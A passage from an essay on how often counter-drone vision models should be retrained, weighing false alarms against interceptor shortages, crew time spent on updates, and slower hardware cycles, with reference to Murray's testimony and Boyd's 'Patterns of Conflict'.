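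An update that reduces false alarms could still be valuable. If half the objects the old model flags are decoys, the 80 interceptors destroy 40 armed drones on average. If an update lowers the share of decoys to a fifth, they destroy 64. A shortage of interceptors therefore makes false alarms more important relative to missed drones, and a defender who tracks only the detection rate could spend weeks improving the wrong measure.

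Updates also take crews' time. If each requires half a day of practice, weekly releases use 7% of a crew's time and daily releases use half. Some updates need no practice, but crews still have to load them. A unit that misses the message gains nothing from the update, as happened at Red Flag.

Sometimes the speed of adaptation is limited by how long it takes to build new hardware. SkyFall needed about three months to get its faster interceptor to battlefield tests. Weekly retraining over that period would have produced about 13 new vision models for the old, slower interceptor.

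Murray warned in his testimony against letting slow hardware practices hold back the software attached to weapons. This is good advice if somebody also uses the software results to choose the next hardware. In "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd suggested a way to combine the two speeds, arguing that the fast rhythm of small units should fit within the slower rhythm of higher levels so that the whole organisation stays cohesive.

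A drone force could retrain weekly on its existing sensors and choose new sensors every quarter. If the models trained over a quarter still confuse a certain decoy with an armed drone, the next purchase should probably be microphones or thermal cameras rather than faster computers for retraining.
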